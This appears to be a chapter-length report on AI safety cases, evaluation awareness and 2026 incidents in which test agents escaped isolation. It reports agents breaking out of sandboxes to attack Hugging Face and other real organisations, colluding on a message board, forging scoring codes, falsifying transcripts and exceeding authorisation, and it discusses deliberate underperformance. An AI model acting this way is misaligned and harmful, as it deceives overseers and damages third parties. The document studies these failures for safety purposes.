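In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined each step of the argument, which is outlined below.

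1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its setting and can use them.
2. Tests can measure both abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests, so it lacks at least one of the two.
4. It therefore cannot cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the three threats behind the first step: a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. The argument that a model would need so much stealth is based on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

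The third step requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The reviewers object that a model with either ability alone might still do harm, and they want the case to show that the model lacks both. But if harm requires both abilities, lacking one is enough. Their objection is therefore to the first step, that harm requires both, which no test of the model can confirm.

### Sixteen tests

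DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers found only two of the stealth tests very informative. In one, the model had to conceal a covert action from start to finish, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring program. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, which is real evidence that it lacked the skills they measured.

A third stealth test involved long-term strategy, so a model could fail it by planning badly. The reviewers thought the results of the remaining two tests were slight evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, current models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected, although this result may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

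The reviewers count the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

For example, suppose a model that lacks situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as one that has it, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely before testing. Eleven independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks situational awareness to 1.5¹¹ / (1.5¹¹ + 1), or about 99%. Three would raise it only to 77%.

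The reviewers give no such figures for the real tests because they consider the necessary estimates too subjective. Instead, they describe the evidence as "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the behaviours DeepMind tested, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

### Which assumptions DeepMind had written down

The reviewers list 20 defeaters for the argument and credit DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. That count may be slightly too low. One of the other ten is that the pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary, but the reviewers elsewhere quote DeepMind describing its own thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

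| Assumption | Who had questioned it |
|---|---|
| No exceptional skill, speed or access lets a model do harm with less stealth | DeepMind |
| AI models will face oversight at least as strong as employees do | DeepMind |
| The tests resemble sabotage in real work | DeepMind |
| Low scores show a lack of ability, not poor testing or deliberate underperformance | DeepMind |
| The few human scores are reliable enough for a comparison | DeepMind |
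| Ordinary oversight of people prevents severe harm | The reviewers |
| Experts agree on how much situational awareness severe harm requires | The reviewers |
| The setting does not supply information or access that the model could not obtain itself | The reviewers |
| Results for the model alone apply to a system with tools and memory | The reviewers |
| Situational awareness does not build up over several sessions | The reviewers |

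DeepMind had been fairly open about weaknesses in its tests and in the comparison with employees. Most of the points the reviewers added concern the first step of the argument and the difference between a model and the system people use.

DeepMind labelled its evidence about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offer two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

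The reviewers count economic losses above $1 billion as severe harm, and Knight Capital lost less than that. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also both accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. But CrowdStrike contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, because one change by someone with the right access was enough to cause it.

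The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold. It also did not specify the system or the oversight the system would have. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Its main claim did not say that the case was restricted to scheming, so the claim seemed to cover harm from any kind of misalignment.

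### Unresolved defeaters and missing confidence

Phuong and colleagues considered their defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, they neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They also did not assess confidence in the main claim. A decision-maker trying to use the assumption-doubt formula would have no value for x.

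The reviewers did not calculate a confidence score either, because they think a score is most useful after the developer has dealt with the defeaters. They conclude that the case has important gaps by the standards of other safety-critical industries. But they attribute the gaps to the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

The reviewers judged the safety case as support for a decision to deploy a model, but DeepMind may have intended it only as research. The documents are ambiguous on this point, although the official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counters the developers' confirmation bias but could introduce the opposite bias.

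DeepMind's part in the review was small. Phuong clarified the main claim before work began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no rebuttal from the company. The reviewers say that working more closely with DeepMind would have let them request missing information early, instead of spending part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

### When a model recognises a test

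*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is being tested. If this changes its behaviour, the tests no longer cover how it acts when it believes its actions are real, even if they copy real tasks in every detail.

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials without seeing harmful behaviour. The 3/n bound on its rate is 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 1%. The 1% bound still assumes that those 300 trials otherwise resemble real use.

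A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that a simulated action harms nobody. It might also deliberately underperform in a test of ability, which would directly undermine an inability argument.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model which were tests. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

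Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

These scores don't show that models reliably recognize real use. In a separate experiment with two questions, six models classified real coding sessions as tests about half the time. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, such mistakes would make it behave well in some real sessions. The benchmark also prompts models to consider whether they are being tested, so it doesn't show how often they think about this unprompted, or whether they act on their answer.

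Another way to measure awareness is to count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't establish a downward trend. They are also lower limits on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

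Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which altering a model's awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied. In other experiments, adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *The Evaluation Differential* points to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also increased situational awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

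### Gemini's successors and the developers' own reports

DeepMind limited its safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. This is an explicit assumption about stationarity, but the reviewers object that the case has a time limit and does not specify a measurable change in ability that would end it. They also point out that the case relies on the models lacking some abilities that DeepMind is working to improve, since an AI assistant that understands its surroundings is more useful.

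In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (The report mentions five stealth tests but gives this result out of four.) DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. These results do not overturn the inability argument, because the model failed most of the tests. But the third step depends on how many tests a model can solve before DeepMind says it has the ability.

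*EvalDetectBench* gives a further reason to doubt the situational-awareness half of the argument. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better. Recognising a test is one form of situational awareness, but DeepMind's eleven tests do not measure it directly. A model can apparently have some of this ability and still fail to change a configuration file. The argument therefore depends more on the stealth tests, only two of which were very informative.

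DeepMind has given capability levels a larger role in its decisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and did not link them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, added a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind now uses an inability argument to decide whether risk is acceptable. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm.

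DeepMind can accept the risk from a model that does reach the tracked level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for the second option, because a model that recognises a test may not show its usual tendencies.

The revised framework states some of its assumptions, including that no outside group will put much more effort into AI research and development than Google does. DeepMind gives this as a reason for using its own progress as evidence about a model's research ability. A rival could dispute the assumption, and a regulator could check it against spending and staff numbers.

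Anthropic has tried another way of exposing its assumptions to criticism. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 included reviews by an internal team and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2025). The stakes were low, because Anthropic had already judged that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy requires such a report. In March 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

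### Many claims that must all hold

A safety case can be weak even if every step in it looks strong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 study led by Stephen Barrett, who also led the DeepMind review, shows this with an inability argument about cyber misuse. The top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It depends on the claims that the system would not make conventional attacks easier in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

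To estimate probabilities for the individual claims, Barrett and his co-authors adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. They used language models in place of the experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it does not make the estimates accurate, and copies of a model may share the same mistake.

They then combined the probabilities for a fragment of the argument with seven components. If all seven must be true and are independent, each needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%, for the fragment to reach 95%. The more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence. It divides a total doubt of 5% by seven, allowing about 0.7% for each component, so the required confidence is almost the same.

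| Independent claims that must all be true | Overall confidence at 95% each | Overall confidence at 99% each | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.9% |

If ten claims are independent and each has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. If the claims are not independent, that probability can be anywhere from 50%, when no two of them are ever false together, to 95%, when they are always either all true or all false.

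The study notes that separate arguments for the same claim could help, and the third step of DeepMind's argument uses two. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that both abilities are necessary, 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%, and confidence in the whole argument is 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%. If the stealth tests are wrong only when the awareness tests are also wrong, for example because the model underperformed on both, confidence in the whole argument falls to 0.9 × 90% = 81%.

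Reporting only "88%" would seem more rigorous than it is, because the figure is based on guessed percentages. Barrett and his co-authors found it hard to get credible numbers, and they think the process is useful mainly because it makes people look for doubts.

### Proposals for stronger cases

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI start too late. They argue that developers tend to call a finished model safe because they cannot find problems with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers reduced the risk throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. AI developers could similarly identify hazards before training, change the training to reduce them, and record the remaining risk.

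The reviewers find a structural fault in the cyber-misuse template that Barrett's team used. The template links the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Such an argument would have to include, for instance, a reason why results on known kinds of attack apply to unknown ones. The reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

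Feakins and colleagues also reject proposals to add a separate "risk case" for AI. They say the MOD considered and rejected the idea, which Haddon-Cave had proposed to replace safety cases rather than supplement them.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case want developers to describe the complete system and its users, identify the weakest parts of the argument, and specify which changes would invalidate it. They also recommend listing the company, not individual employees, as the safety case's author, because the company takes responsibility for the decision and employees may find it uncomfortable to have their work criticised.

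A good document is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write down what they understand and what they don't, and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They also propose a list of *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that people know to be false but consider accurate enough for the decision. The list would make these assumptions explicit, along with the reasons for tolerating them.

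They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. The exercise changed the company's plans and its safety argument, but they have not yet tested whether the proposed checks reveal what a decision-maker understands. They add that such companies would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which developers do not currently provide.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 criteria for recording defeaters, drawn from 46 papers and grouped under six questions. The card below is an invented example for one of the defeaters in the DeepMind review.

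| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The tests examined the model without the tools and memory it has in use |
| Who? | Outside reviewers with experience in AI and safety engineering |
| When? | During a review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case in 2026 |
| Where? | Internal use in which the model can run code and keep notes between sessions |
| Why? | Tools and memory may supply abilities that the model lacks by itself |
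| How? | Test the complete system, record the remaining risk, and repeat the tests whenever a tool is added |

The last entry matters most for stationarity because it records which change should prompt another review. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records of defeaters let developers game audits and "project false confidence" in a safety case. They have applied the cards to two systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help other engineers. A card can also only cover a defeater that someone has found, and ten of the 20 in the DeepMind review were discovered only when outsiders looked for them.

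## AI agent tests of 2026 that were assumed to be isolated

A test of a dangerous ability is safe only if the test environment is *isolated*, meaning that nothing the system does in it can affect the outside world. Knight and Leveson could assume isolation because their students' missile programs only processed simulated radar data. But an *AI agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can search for a way out of the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

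Isolation also affects what the results mean. If an agent can get answers or help from outside, its score no longer measures the skill the testers had in mind.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that protect its products. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, closed environments for untrusted programs, without direct internet access. They could still install software from an internal service that stored copies of public packages.

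According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, on 8 July agents began using a flaw in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from an internal research model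 that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time | None reported |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
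| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by another route | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

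Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible but had already reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, although responders had found one the week before. OpenAI had monitoring and people who investigated the alerts, but for weeks nobody concluded that the isolation had failed. The Nimrod team had likewise failed to reconsider its safety case after a duct ruptured on another aircraft.

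METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. The dates in the table are therefore based on OpenAI's own account.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests used environments supplied by Irregular, an outside company. The models' instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the environments did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

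In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The false statement about internet access may have contributed to the harm. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Models may behave better than usual when they suspect a test, but these models treated real companies as part of an exercise. Correct instructions might not have prevented the harm, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and still did not stop. The internal model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns that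 three incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

| Question about isolation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone written it down? | Yes, in the intended design, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone had listed the package service as a possible way out | Yes, in the model's instructions, but Anthropic does not say what its agreement with Irregular required |
| Had anyone checked it? | OpenAI mentions earlier security tests but not whether they covered this route | Not carefully enough to find the open connection |
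| Did anyone monitor it? | Yes, but staff did not stop the tests after the early alerts | Not in real time |
| How long did the failure last? | 55 days from the first known internet access through the service to the containment measures of 20 July | About three months, from April to late July |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has internet access. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a live connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be one in 100. Anthropic also does not say how many incidents its review might have missed. Neither of the two organisations it reached before publishing had noticed the intrusion.

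In SC Media, Gordon Rios, a scientist at the company Magnitude, blames the gap between "assumed and actual configuration". He says the AI industry has spent far less time checking what its models can reach than making them more powerful.

### What the test results were worth

OpenAI had both a breach, which can do great harm without changing a test's average score, and cheating, which can make the score unreliable even if it harms no one.

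In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a secret code to prove that its attack succeeded. The agents worked out how to generate the code for any task without carrying out the attack. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these codes, although the agents wrongly believed that it also checked how they had obtained them.

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible, so a reported success on one of them should make a reviewer look for cheating. The unsolved tasks also encouraged cheating. An agent that honestly solved all the others would score 78%, while one that submitted generated codes could score 100%. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

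The agents cooperated, which violated the assumption that trials are independent. When an agent succeeds by using another agent's tools, the result shows what the group can do. Repeating the run with the same message board adds little new evidence.

The records also became less reliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records or runs, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published.

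Although the scores became doubtful, the attack was strong evidence of the models' ability. They could break into a well-defended company, so it would have been a mistake to infer otherwise from poor ExploitGym results.

OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its products use. This result is preliminary and comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, so it is weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would prevent a different kind of attack.

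Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would hardly change an average over all of them. But a model could also have used the open connection to look up answers without attacking anyone, and Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened.

### Whether a proof would have helped

People who distrust empirical testing can find support in both incidents. The tests were meant to show how dangerous the models were, but they put outsiders at risk because nobody had confirmed that the environments were isolated.

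A formal guarantee would have needed the same assumption. If the AI system that plans the power grid's schedule found a forgotten connection to the grid's controls, it could bypass the gatekeeper. The proof about its schedules would still be valid but would no longer protect anyone.

Engineers could try to prove that the environment is isolated. A cautious version of this might have worked for OpenAI. Suppose the engineers had mapped the network and assumed that an agent could take over any service it could reach. This is a sound over-approximation of the kind Ammann recommends. The agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so the map would have shown a way out even if nobody knew about the flaw. The engineers would then have had to cut the service off from the agents or from the internet. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment only after the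 attack.

The same method would have failed at Anthropic if the engineers had drawn the map from the intended design, which had no internet connection. Trying to open a web page from each test machine would have been far more useful. The error was a mismatch between the design and the real system, as were most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified software. The engineers would also have to repeat the connection test after every configuration change, or use a runtime monitor.

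### Safety cases for training runs

The isolation problem also affects training. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for completing tasks, and agents practise in environments much like those used for tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

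The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three layers of protection. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, containment should keep them inside their sandboxes, and monitoring should detect misbehaviour in time to pause the run. Few of the assumptions behind these layers could be proved.

| Assumption | Strongest evidence available |
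|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the stored transcripts | Proof for the storage software, if the hardware and the people in charge of it are trustworthy |
| A run pauses if nobody answers an urgent alert | Proof for the control program |
| No network route leads from the sandbox to the internet | Proof for a network map, and tests that the real network matches it |
| The model cannot break through the sandbox | Attacks by the strongest available models |
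| The monitor notices misbehaviour | Measured detection rates for known kinds of misbehaviour |
| Training does not reward cheating | Reviews of the tasks and samples of the model's behaviour |
| The model's written reasoning continues to reveal what it intends | Measurements on current models, with no assurance about later ones |

To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one violation in 100, evaluators would need to test it on about 300 independent violations and see it detect them all, according to the 3/n bound. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would count as far fewer than 700 independent violations, because they copied each other.

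Training also violates the assumption of stationarity, because it is meant to change the model. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The guidelines therefore recommend repeatedly attacking the sandbox with versions of the model taken from the training run. Each result still applies mainly to the version used.

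The rules for approving a run address some of the failures in the Nimrod case. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If anyone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

On 27 June, staff answered the alert and let the run continue, so an automatic pause after an unanswered alert would not have helped. A rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) would have been more useful. Under that rule, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the most urgent kind of alert is false. In July, more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the attack on Hugging Face,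 so even a response that took several hours could have prevented the attack.

The proposal does not cover the use of finished models by the company or its customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure the proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

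### Developments to December 2026

The changes OpenAI made in August did not fully restore isolation. In September, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest about its own actions in tests and had gone beyond what users authorised.

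OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases and believes frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI still assumes that training is isolated, but it now continually tests this assumption by having its strongest models try to escape the training environment. It also monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools, so it no longer relies on sandboxes alone.

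On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor the model reliably. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

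Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its July review and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. It later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to security incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation on the pace of AI development.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's November proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.
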